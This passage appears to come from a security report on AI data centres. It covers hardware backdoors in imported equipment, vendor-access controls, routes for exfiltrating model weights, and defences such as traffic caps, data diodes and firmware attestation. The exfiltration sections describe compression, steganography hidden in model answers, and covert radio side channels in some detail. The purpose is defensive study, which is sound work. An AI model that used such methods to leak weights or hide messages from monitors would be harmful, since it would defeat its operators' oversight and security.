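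Neither source named a manufacturer, and outside researchers have had no device to examine. pv magazine said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the account. Schneier, a security specialist, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". The German broadcaster DW later reported that nobody is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid, but it quoted a cybersecurity expert, Swantje Westphal, who considered the threat real.

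A radio missing from the product documents could be a tool for sabotage, a service feature, or a leftover from a circuit board that the manufacturer uses in several models. Outsiders can't tell which without the part, its firmware or a record of its traffic.

According to the same Reuters report, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. This may not have required a hidden device, because a vendor's ordinary connection can be enough to switch equipment off. The US restrictions of July 2026 on foreign-made grid inverters therefore cover models with any remote connection, declared or hidden, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains.

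### Cellular modems on port cranes

Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned company, made nearly 80% of the cranes that load and unload container ships at US ports. In March 2024, news organisations reported that an investigation by US House committees had found cellular modems on some of these cranes. In September, the committees published their findings and concluded that ZPMC could "serve as a Trojan horse" if it wished (Schuler, 2024, *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security*). The committees also said that ZPMC had repeatedly asked ports for remote access to its cranes.

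ZPMC denied that its cranes put any port at risk (Lin, 2024, *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company*). In a Xinhua article translated in Pekingnology's *ZPMC rebuts U.S. spying accusation over cellular modems*, Tang Qingyun, a senior engineer at ZPMC, said that 99% of its cranes left the factory without modems and that customers had specifically requested modems on the rest. Tang suggested that American ports had either ordered the modems or bought them separately, and that checking batch and product numbers would settle the matter.

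One unnamed port operator wrote, in a letter that the Wall Street Journal saw, that the modems were not part of an existing contract but that it had known about them. They were for a "mobile diagnostic and monitoring" service that it had not joined. This undermines ZPMC's claim that customers had asked for all the modems, but it also makes a covert operation less likely, at least at that port.

The Maritime Administration's *Study of Cybersecurity and National Security Threats* (2024) reports that Coast Guard teams had examined more than 92 Chinese-built ZPMC port cranes and found no weaknesses unique to foreign-made ones. The agency repeatedly asked the officials it consulted whether they knew of anyone exploiting a foreign-made crane at a US port, and they always said no. Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Sees Cyber Vulnerabilities In Chinese-Built Port Cranes* reports that a Coast Guard admiral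 traced the cranes' weaknesses to open connections for outside monitoring and maintenance.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *CTIME 2024*, an annual report on maritime cybersecurity, confirms that Coast Guard teams found modems that the original contracts did not include or the owners had not noticed. The modems were on the spreaders, the frames that grip the containers. ZPMC's cranes contain parts from several countries, so a spreader's modem could have come from another supplier. The teams also found default passwords, shared administrator accounts and Windows XP, which would give an intruder other ways in.

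They saw no malicious activity, but the Coast Guard warned against reading too much into that because most of its missions had looked for weaknesses instead of intruders. It also expected a skilled intruder to use the crane's normal functions, and such activity is hard to tell from legitimate work when staff share accounts and nobody keeps central logs. In a talk the following year, *From Shanghai to the Shore*, Miltenberger (2025) still described "surprise cellular modems" among the findings from more than 350 days of missions.

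### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made monitor that shows hospital patients' heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. On 30 January 2025, CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* reported that all three firmware versions CISA tested contained a function that contacts a fixed internet address, copies files from it and overwrites the monitor's software. The address belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the product.

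CISA considered it "very unlikely" that this was an update mechanism. The function did not check whether the files were genuine or record which version it had installed, and it switched on the network connection even if the hospital had turned it off. On a simulated network that CISA set up with an invented patient, the monitor began sending the patient's data to the same address as soon as it started. CISA saw the monitor try to reach the university over the real internet but saw no data exchanged. Contec sent CISA two attempted fixes, and the second still contained the function.

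The security company Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and reached a different conclusion. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec printed the address in its manuals and instructed hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. On a network set up that way, the data and updates would stay inside the hospital. Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address that belonged to someone else instead of one reserved for private networks. In any hospital that ignored the instruction, the monitor would try to contact the outside address.

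Claroty could trigger the update only by pressing a button while the monitor was starting up, and it found no file server at the university's address. It judged the design dangerous but probably not malicious. Claroty had demonstrated an attack on the monitor in 2022.

CISA's revised advisory of 25 February, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, describes two update functions. One runs when a user selects an update from the menu, and the other needs the button press. CISA said that the first "could serve as a backdoor", which is weaker wording than the January title, and that it knew of no public exploitation. It still advised hospitals to take the monitors off their networks.

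Claroty's explanation fits the evidence better. A spy would have little reason to print the address in the manual or to depend on a hospital employee to start the update. But even if Contec meant no harm, the monitor was dangerous to its users, because it could send patient data to whoever controlled the address without anyone pressing a button.

### Telling malice from convenience

An undocumented connection is weak evidence of malice because honest manufacturers also leave things out of their documents. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 is malicious and always adds a hidden modem, while 5% of honest suppliers fit a modem and forget to document it. Among 100,000 suppliers, 100 malicious and 4,995 honest ones would then have an undocumented modem. Finding such a modem would therefore raise the chance that its supplier is malicious from 0.1% to about 2%.

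Better evidence would show what the connection is for. Investigators could find out who ordered the modem and pays for its data plan, where its traffic goes, and whether it can do things that repairs don't require. Deliberate concealment, such as disguised code or a false log entry, would be strong evidence. Nobody has published such evidence about the inverters. For the cranes, there are letters and inspections but no public record of the modems' traffic. The Contec dispute got furthest because anyone could buy a monitor and read its firmware.

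American products deserve the same test. An administrator in China who had not read NVIDIA's documents would see the Fleet Intelligence agent as a program that regularly sends serial numbers and network addresses to the United States. The published code and list of data make an innocent purpose much easier to believe.

### Controlling a vendor's access

An operator can restrict a connection without knowing why the vendor put it there. Operators rarely publish how much these restrictions slow repairs, so any figures for the delay are rough estimates.

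The Coast Guard found that the ports with the best crane security had challenged vendors' demands for remote access during contract negotiations. It recommends regularly physically inspecting equipment to check that it matches the contract, and removing modems that the equipment doesn't need. If an operator refuses remote access entirely, some repairs will have to wait a day or more for an engineer to travel.

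If an operator allows remote access but no standing access, the vendor has no working account until the operator's staff activate one. When a switch in a training cluster starts dropping packets at two in the morning, activating the account takes a few minutes if someone is on duty and could take hours if not.

A second employee then approves the request, which names the engineer, the switch, the fault and the time when the account will stop working. Approval might take 10 to 30 minutes, and the computing time lost depends on what has stopped. If each fault idles one server with eight AI chips, ten 30-minute delays in a day waste 40 chip-hours, less than 0.02% of the 240,000 available in a cluster of 10,000 chips. If one fault halts a training run across the whole cluster, a single 30-minute delay wastes 5,000 chip-hours. An operator can limit such losses by keeping an approver on call and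 enough spare equipment to restart the run without waiting for the repair.

The engineer connects through a monitored gateway, a locked-down server that checks the engineer's identity and allows a connection only to the faulty switch. This adds a minute or two, or longer if the vendor's tools don't work through the gateway. The operator should hold the gateway's keys, because the intruder at the Treasury used a key that belonged to the vendor. For systems with no permanent outside connection, the Coast Guard suggests using a single port and cable. Each repair then also has to wait for someone to plug in the cable. Security staff are notified when this happens and confirm afterwards that the system is isolated again.

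Operators also need a way to reach their equipment in an emergency. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres and took down the separate network that engineers would have used to repair them. The company had to send people to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them, and the outage lasted about six hours.

During the session, the gateway records the engineer's commands and screen and stores the recording where the engineer can't delete it. Recording adds almost no time to the repair, but reviewing the sessions takes staff time. Each engineer needs a separate account, or the recording won't identify who entered the commands. It also won't show what a new firmware file does after the engineer installs it.

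The firewall blocks all outbound traffic except to listed addresses, and the operator leaves this rule in place between repairs. It would have stopped a Contec monitor from reaching the university. The rule causes no delay unless the vendor moves its service to a new address. Telemetry and downloads may then fail for several hours while staff find the cause and update the list. The rule does not block traffic sent through a cellular modem, and data can still leave through an approved connection to the vendor.

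If the switch needs new firmware, staff download it to a separate machine, check its signature and install it on a spare switch with no internet connection. They watch for faults and attempts to contact unfamiliar addresses, then update a few working switches before the rest. A basic test might take a day or two and a full rollout several weeks. These checks can still miss a careful attacker, since the malicious SolarWinds update had a valid signature and stayed inactive for up to two weeks. Waiting also leaves known flaws open, so testing needs to be shorter when attackers are already using the flaws an update fixes. To get the failing switch working that night, staff could reinstall an earlier version they have already tested. This might take less than an hour, but it would bring back any flaws the newer version had fixed.

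## Taking data out, and network designs that limit it

A stolen vendor login or an altered switch can give an attacker access to data inside a data centre, but the attacker still has to get a copy out. IAPS lists three routes: the main networks, the management network and covert channels, which carry data through things not designed for communication, such as stray radio signals. Whether a route is fast enough depends on how much data the attacker wants.

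### Three routes out

Ordinary networks have the most capacity for taking data out. A data centre that serves the public sends answers, images and files to the internet all day, and an intruder on a machine with an outside connection can upload stolen files the same way. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data from NVIDIA. The company confirmed the theft of employee credentials and some proprietary information, but not the amount. A large upload to an unfamiliar address is fairly easy to spot, so a careful attacker would hide the data in traffic that the operator expects to see.

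The management network is slow compared with the rest of an AI cluster, but a BMC's network port typically runs at 1 gigabit per second, which is enough to move a terabyte in a little over two hours. Some BMCs can also read the server's main memory, so an intruder might not need to use the main network. The intruder would still need a route from the management network to the outside, such as a vendor's support connection, an administrator's laptop or a forgotten cellular modem.

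Covert channels matter when neither network connects to the outside, or when the operator monitors both closely. Software or hidden hardware varies something physical, such as a chip's radio emissions or a server's power use, and a nearby receiver turns the variations back into data. Unlike the other two routes, this requires the attacker to have equipment or a person close to the machine.

### How long a theft takes

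The time a transfer takes is

time = 8*S* / (*kB*)

where *S* is the size of the data in bytes, *k* is the factor by which the attacker can compress it, and *B* is the rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Without compression (*k* = 1), sending it out takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home broadband. Sending out a 256-bit encryption key takes only about four minutes, even at one bit per second.

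A channel too slow to carry model weights can still carry encryption keys, and a key may be as valuable as the weights. For example, an attacker who has already copied an encrypted checkpoint from a backup site needs only the key to use it.

The speed of a leak also determines whether anyone can intervene. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before a person can react, leaks over days or weeks that give security staff time to respond, and leaks so slow that the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. Its example of a very fast leak is 10,000 compromised servers that each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. A limit on each server would do little to stop this, so an operator has to limit the total data leaving the site.

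### Compressing the weights first

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how much smaller a model can get under this looser requirement in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026).

The method cuts each layer's weights into short groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a small table of typical patterns. It then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the tables and trains the model a little more to recover the performance lost in compression.

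The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a reduction of about 14-fold that they round to 16. After the repair training, it scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the model's knowledge had come from the stolen weights.

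The evidence for larger models is thinner. The score of a version with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. That version had received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the test does not show whether larger models are harder to compress or just needed more repair. The paper's claim that compression could reach 100-fold relies on a model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues measured how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals but did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

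If compression to 1.15 bits per weight did work for the trillion-weight model, *k* would be about 7, because that model starts at 8 bits per weight rather than 16. The transfer at 1 megabit per second would then take 13 days instead of 93. If the operator already stored the weights at four bits, the thief could compress them less, but the final size would be the same.

#### Hiding weights in answers

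Brown and colleagues also modelled a complete theft. They assumed the attacker already controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The operator inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker opens fake customer accounts and hides the weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers to them, a technique called steganography.

The model in their example resembles GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. They allowed for up to 200,000 fake accounts a day, with a tenth of each answer's data available for the hidden message, and 32-fold compression. At those upper limits, their formula gives these times:

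| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

With an assumed 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression would raise a thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83% for text alone.

These figures are useful mainly for comparison. Brown and colleagues assume that the chance of detection stays the same however much the attacker sends, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Sending doctored answers to 200,000 accounts would surely attract more attention than sending them to a few hundred. The 32-fold compression is also beyond what they showed to work well. At slightly less compression, the small model's score had already dropped to 48.4%. But the difference between text and images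 does not depend on those assumptions. An operator could take advantage of that difference by generating images and audio on separate servers, so that only text leaves the machines that hold the main model's weights.

The defence in the paper that needs the fewest resources is a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when each copy was in use but does not prevent theft. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training, though Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a mathematical way to realign the pieces and recovered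 a working layer, although recovering the whole model proved much harder.

Rinberg and colleagues address messages hidden in a language model's answers. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers that a computer can reproduce from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can therefore rerun a sample of requests with the same seeds and check whether the model would have given those answers. Small calculation differences between machines still let an attacker hide some data. In tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, the check cut the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

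Small secrets can still get through. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that a later version of the check failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when the attacks carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long article.

### Leaking weights by radio

A supplier could also design the hardware itself to send data out. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues designed a hardware Trojan for Wi-Fi devices that run AI models, such as smart cameras (*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, 2025). The Trojan connects the memory that holds the model's weights to the Wi-Fi transmitter.

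Every Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise with the signal. The pattern uses several radio frequencies at once, and the Trojan makes some of them 15% weaker to represent ones and leaves others unchanged to represent zeros. The intended receiver discards the pattern after using it, and its error rate does not rise. An attacker within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors, records the pattern and reads one byte from each transmission.

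This carried 3,105 bytes per second and added about 1% to the circuitry in use. At that rate, the largest model they tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, would take just under two hours to send. With a weak signal, the attacker would need up to nine copies to correct the errors. The test board had no room for an AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The prototype therefore demonstrates the radio channel well, but not the connection to a working AI chip's memory.

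An AI data centre is a much harder setting. Its servers normally have no Wi-Fi transmitter, so the supplier would have to add a radio and an antenna, which an inspector could find. Someone would also have to keep a receiver inside or just outside a guarded building. The weights are also tens of thousands of times larger. At 3,105 bytes per second, sending a terabyte would take about ten years, though a 256-bit key would take only about a hundredth of a second.

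Some covert channels work without an added radio. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collects laboratory test results on covert channels in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The table adds the time each channel would need to transmit a terabyte.

| Channel | Rate | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel, with added transducers | 17 Mbit/s | 5 days |
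| Radio emissions from ordinary memory chips, at very close range | 300 kbit/s | 10 months |
| The same emissions through a 15 cm concrete wall | 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |
| Power use, varied by software and read from the power line | 1 kbit/s | 250 years |
| Magnetic field through a metal enclosure, at 1.5 metres | 40 bit/s | 6,300 years |

All of these channels could carry a key in under seven seconds. The fastest needed purpose-built devices pressed against clean, flat metal, and a hall full of servers would be noisier than a laboratory. The channels that work with unmodified hardware are too slow to get a large model out while it is still valuable.

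MIRI's suggested defence relies on a basic result of information theory. The most data a channel can carry is

*C* = *W* log₂(1 + signal / noise)

where *C* is in bits per second and *W* is the width of the frequency band in hertz. Metal walls weaken the signal, and a jammer raises the noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals far more than that, but AI racks need large openings for air, power and cables. MIRI therefore combines a cheaper enclosure with jamming, filters on the power cables and a gap where the cooling water falls through air, which stops sound from travelling along it.

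MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, at most about 0.5% of the racks' price, excluding guards and inspections. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends that others build and attack a prototype before relying on the design. The design was meant for a different problem, checking that a data centre's owner obeys an international agreement. MIRI assumes that the owner will avoid any method with a high risk of exposure. A supplier might also avoid such methods to protect its export sales, but a state that needs to succeed only once might accept the risk.

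### Sabotage needs no way out

None of these limits stops an attacker who wants to break something. Firmware that switches off a transceiver's laser after a certain number of hours needs no outside connection. The attacker doesn't need the firmware to report back either, because customers will complain publicly when a large AI service fails.

Encryption and traffic limits therefore do little against sabotage. Spare parts, staggered updates and equipment from more than one supplier help more, because they limit how much fails at once and how long it stays broken. Spares matter especially if the country behind the sabotage also makes the replacements. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a forecast that China would delay shipments of components needed to repair American data centres after an attack. Whether or not this happens, American data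 centres do depend on China for parts that have few other makers.

### Designs that contain an untrusted part

Replacing every foreign component would take years, and a domestic one can have a backdoor too. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, that there was no time to bring the supply chain to the United States, so AI companies needed other controls. The aim is to arrange the network so that a compromised part can do little harm.

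#### Separated networks

A compromised part can't send data out if nothing connects it to the outside. The back-end fabric needs no internet connection, and cooling controllers don't need access to the servers that hold weights. Operators can also block traffic between BMCs, so that an intruder in one can't spread directly to the others.

How much this helps depends on how the operator separates the networks. Many data centres use virtual networks, in which a single switch carries several kinds of traffic and keeps them apart with labels. A compromised switch can ignore the labels, so virtual networks alone don't contain it. Operators can avoid this problem by using separate cables and switches, or by placing a firewall from another supplier between the networks.

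#### Encryption that the switch cannot undo

If the network cards or AI chips at each end soundly encrypt the data, a malicious switch or transceiver between them can't read the weights or prompts passing through it. This design does more than any other to make a switch's origin less important as a spying risk. Many back-end fabrics don't yet encrypt traffic this way, so it still matters who made their switches.

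The same idea can apply inside a server. NVIDIA describes a system in which protected areas of the main processor and the AI chip handle the weights, while the rest of the server, including its operating system, can't read them. The operator then has to trust only the two chips and their firmware, not the whole machine. Commercial versions of such systems generally don't protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD chips. Someone who handled the server during shipping or repair could install such a device.

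#### Caps on outbound traffic

An operator can also choose *B* in the formula by limiting how fast data may leave. If a company wants the theft of its trillion-weight model to take at least a year, even after compression to 1.15 bits per weight, it would have to cap the rate at about 36 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem. That would still allow about 750 words of plain text per second, which could serve a small research group.

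A cap on outgoing data would not be enough for a public chatbot. If 100 million users each receive ten pages a day, the text alone averages about 280 megabits per second. A thief using all of that capacity could take a terabyte in eight hours, but this would displace customers' answers and someone would notice. A thief who quietly used 1% of the capacity would need only 33 days, or 5 with compression. Public services therefore need checks on the content of answers as well as a cap.

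Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls on outbound bandwidth among the measures that protect its models' weights, although the company aimed these measures at non-state attackers.

A cap only works if the device enforcing it is trustworthy, so the suspect switch can't be the one to enforce it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware that physically can't send data faster than the cap. The cap also has to cover every exit, including the management network, since one forgotten 20-megabit-per-second modem would let a terabyte out in under five days. Companies that train one model across several sites have to exchange far more data between those sites than a strict cap allows.

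#### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. A typical one has a laser at one end and a light detector at the other, with no laser to send anything back. Software can't reverse its direction, even if it contains bugs or backdoors.

A data diode has to point in the right direction for the threat. One that lets sensor readings out of a cooling system stops an outsider from sending commands in, but does not prevent leaks. To stop data from leaving a cluster through a link, the diode has to allow only inbound traffic such as updates, which can still carry malicious code. Either arrangement rules out two-way remote diagnostics. With an outbound diode, for example, a vendor could receive error logs but could not log in to make the repair.

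A service that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so its operator can't rely on a single diode. Data could still be hidden in the outgoing traffic, including in details that the receiving software ignores. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway that would remove hidden messages from packet timing, packet headers and the physical signal. For fibre links, MIRI suggests a related step: a trusted device at the boundary would convert the light into electrical signals and then generate fresh light. This would remove anything a malicious transceiver had hidden in an extra colour or in the light's polarisation. MIRI expects this to need only a handful of extra transceivers for a group of racks that only runs models.

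#### Equipment from different suppliers

Mixing suppliers can protect against spying or against sabotage, depending on how the operator connects the equipment. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose putting two encryption devices from different makers in series on every link between sites, so that a spy would have to defeat both. If each device independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.25%. But a single compromised device could cut the link, and the chance that at least one was compromised would be nearly 10%.

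If parallel paths use switches from different suppliers, sabotage by one supplier leaves the other path working, but either supplier could read any unencrypted traffic that crosses its own switches. An operator worried about both sabotage and spying could use different suppliers for the parallel paths and encrypt the data at the endpoints.

The calculation assumes that the two products have nothing important in common. Two server brands that both use AMI's MegaRAC firmware don't provide two independent BMCs, so buyers need to know who wrote the firmware before they can rely on mixing brands.

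### RAND's secure inference data centre

These methods appear together in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which the American research organisation RAND published on 4 August 2026. It proposes data centres designed from the start to protect trained models against the most capable states. They would only do inference, which means running finished models, not training new ones.

RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes. Formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proved to follow their specification, control what passes between the parts. RAND also recommends limiting equipment, down to the design of its circuits, to the features the job requires, since every extra feature gives an attacker something else to exploit.

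RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. With limited connectivity, a model could not freely search the web or work in a customer's files. Fixed software would close the update route that attackers used against SolarWinds and ASUS, but it would also delay repairs to newly discovered flaws. Restricted access would slow the replacement of failed hardware, so the operator would have to buy spare capacity or accept reduced service between visits.

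About four months earlier, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026; Comer works at RAND) had described similar choices for protecting an AI data centre against attack by a state. Comer and Young chose a service that runs intermittently and tolerates delays, with fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few deliveries and very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". That may be true against the strongest attackers, but most operators need a general-purpose data centre, and separated networks and traffic caps would still make theft harder there.

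RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says builders could use proven technology today, but it also calls for detailed design work and prototypes. The individual parts may be mature, but that does not show how well a whole facility would work or what it would cost to run.

### What the operator still has to trust

Containment reduces the number of parts whose origin matters for data theft. If the endpoints encrypt their traffic, the origin of ordinary switches and transceivers no longer matters for this risk. The same is true of cooling controllers that have no path to the servers, although their makers could still stop the cooling.

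An operator still has to trust the main processors and AI chips, because they have to decrypt the weights to use them. It also has to trust the network cards or encryption devices that hold keys, the firmware in all of these, and the devices that enforce the traffic cap or check the model's answers. The people who configure them have to be trusted too. This is still a demanding list, but it is short enough for a large company to focus its inspections and bargaining power on it.

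Containment works the same way for a Chinese operator using American chips. If a company in Shanghai ran NVIDIA's H20 on a network with no outside connection and no unexplained radios, a hidden tracker in the chip would have no practical way to report its location, and nobody in the United States could send the chip a shutdown command, although a timer inside it could still switch it off.

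## Checking hardware and firmware for tampering

Even in a well-contained network, an operator has to trust some chips and firmware, which it can check before and after installation. Suppose it has ordered 1,000 switches like Edgecore's, and the first have arrived. Every available check compares something about a switch with a reference, so it misses any change that an attacker made to both.

| Check | What the operator examines | What it compares this with |
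|---|---|---|
| Seals and custody records | The box and its route | The sender's seal numbers and shipping plan |
| Visual and X-ray inspection | The board and its parts | The manufacturer's drawings |
| Known-good comparison | Parts, stored firmware, power use | A unit the operator already trusts |
| Firmware hash | The firmware file | A number the vendor published |
| Firmware signature | The file and its signature | The vendor's public key |
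| Measured boot and attestation | The code that ran at start-up | Expected values, usually from the vendor |
| Bill of materials | The vendor's list of parts | Lists of known flaws and restricted suppliers |
| Traffic monitoring | The switch's connections | The connections its job requires |

### Opening the box

Staff first look for broken seals and for gaps in the custody record, a signed log of everyone who handled the shipment. An unexplained two-day stop is a good reason to set a switch aside. But seals mostly catch careless tampering. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that it could defeat all of the more than 200 kinds of seal it tested, usually within minutes and with simple tools. A factory seal also can't reveal tampering that happened in the factory before the seal was applied.

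A technician can then open the switch and compare the board with its drawings. Camera images can reveal an added chip, and X-rays can show parts hidden under other chips or inside a transceiver's casing. These methods could find the kind of implant that Bloomberg described, but they can't find altered firmware. They may also miss a lookalike chip with different circuits inside, because ordinary X-ray machines for circuit boards resolve details of roughly a micrometre, far larger than a modern transistor.

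If the manufacturer won't share its drawings, the operator can use a trusted switch as the reference. Staff compare its photographs, power use and flash chip contents with those of the switch being checked. Many differences aren't signs of tampering, because manufacturers often buy the same part from several suppliers. If the attacker altered every unit, the trusted switch has the same change, so staff won't detect it by comparing the two.

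Thorough inspection is slow, so operators usually examine a sample. If an attacker altered five of 1,000 switches and the operator examines 20 at random, it has about a 10% chance of picking an altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to examine about 450. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting changes to a whole batch than changes to a few boxes intercepted by an intelligence agency.

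### Comparing a chip with its design

To find an altered transistor, an inspector has to look inside the chip. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium published a test of how well this works. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. (The numbers are industry labels, and smaller ones mean smaller circuits.)

One group made 40 small changes to the design files of existing chips, because manufacturing chips with real Trojans would have been expensive. A second group ground the chips down, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to compare thousands of images with the altered files. The second group found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations tested.

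The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that make up a digital chip. The rate per cell was low, but only about one alarm in 15 was genuine, so an inspector would have to examine each one closely.

The results are encouraging for a chip designer that wants to check its foundry. They are less useful to a switch buyer, because the comparison destroys the chip and requires design files that the designer rarely shares. The comparison also can't find a Trojan that the designer put in those files. The Tomahawk 6 and current AI chips have much smaller circuits than the 28-nanometre chip and contain many billions of transistors, so the 37-out-of-40 result may not carry over to them.

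Some tampering barely alters a chip's appearance. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a foundry could weaken a random number generator without altering its wiring, by changing only the doping (the impurities that set electrical behaviour) of a few transistors. Another team showed a year later that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but the inspector has to image the right layer.

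### Hashes and signatures

Firmware is easier to check than hardware because staff can copy it without damaging the switch. They can calculate a firmware file's hash and compare it with the hash on the vendor's website. A match rules out a faulty download or a change by a distributor, but not an intruder who has taken over the website and replaced both the file and the published hash.

A signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The vendor signs the file's hash with a private key, and the switch checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer stored in the switch. Anyone who alters the file needs the private key to sign it again.

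A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed this exact file, not that the code is harmless or that the vendor knew what it was signing. The malicious SolarWinds and ASUS updates both had valid signatures. Old versions with known flaws still have valid signatures, so a device also needs a rule against installing earlier versions.

Private keys can leak as well. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI published stolen data that included firmware-signing keys for 57 products, according to Binarly. A year later, Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models relied on test keys from AMI. Some of these keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one had leaked online. A device can also check signatures badly, as Supermicro's BMCs did.

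### Measured boot and attestation

Checking a file before installation does not show what the switch is running a month later. NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193 (2018), call for devices that accept only authenticated updates, detect unauthorised changes and can restore a good copy of their firmware. A recovery mechanism independent of the installed firmware would have helped against iLOBleed, an implant that blocked firmware updates.

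Secure boot blocks unsigned code, while measured boot lets code run but keeps a record of it. Before each stage of the start-up starts, the stage before it calculates the new code's hash and sends it to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM combines this with the value it already holds:

new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of the next stage)

Software can extend this chain but can't set the value directly, so malicious code that starts later can't erase the record of how it was loaded. Any change to the code or the order in which the stages run produces a different final value.

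Attestation lets the operator check that value from another machine. For each check, the operator's server sends the switch a new random number, and the TPM signs this number together with its recorded values. The server then compares the values with the expected ones. The new number prevents an intruder from reusing an answer from before the break-in.

Many parts of a switch or server have their own firmware. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, lets a BMC or main processor check the identity and firmware of those parts. A network card, for example, can prove its identity with a certificate from its maker and return signed measurements of its firmware. Older and simpler parts often don't support SPDM, so the operator can't check their firmware this way.

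A platform certificate lists the models and serial numbers of a machine's parts. The manufacturer signs it at the factory and ties it to the machine's TPM. On delivery, software reads the numbers again and compares them with the list. This catches a swapped drive or memory module, but it misses a replacement that reports the original's serial number, a part with no readable number, and anything added before the manufacturer made the list.

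#### The first link in the chain

Measured boot relies on a root of trust, which makes the first measurement and which no earlier code can check. In 2019, the American company Red Balloon Security showed that an intruder with administrator access could switch off the root of trust's check in many Cisco products. Cisco had built the root of trust with a programmable chip, and the intruder could rewrite the chip's configuration.

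In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a shared design for a small block of circuitry that companies can build into their processors, AI chips and network chips. The block starts first, protects the keys that identify the chip and measures the firmware that loads after it. Its circuit design and code are public, so buyers in any country can study them. But studying them does not show whether a foundry built the circuit correctly. Checking that requires comparing the manufactured chip with its design, as Puschner and colleagues did.

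A root of trust can detect some hardware implants that checking a copy of the flash chip's contents would miss. Hudson's device changed firmware on its way from the flash chip to the BMC. If the root of trust loads the code into its own memory, hashes that copy and then runs it, the hash will reveal the change.

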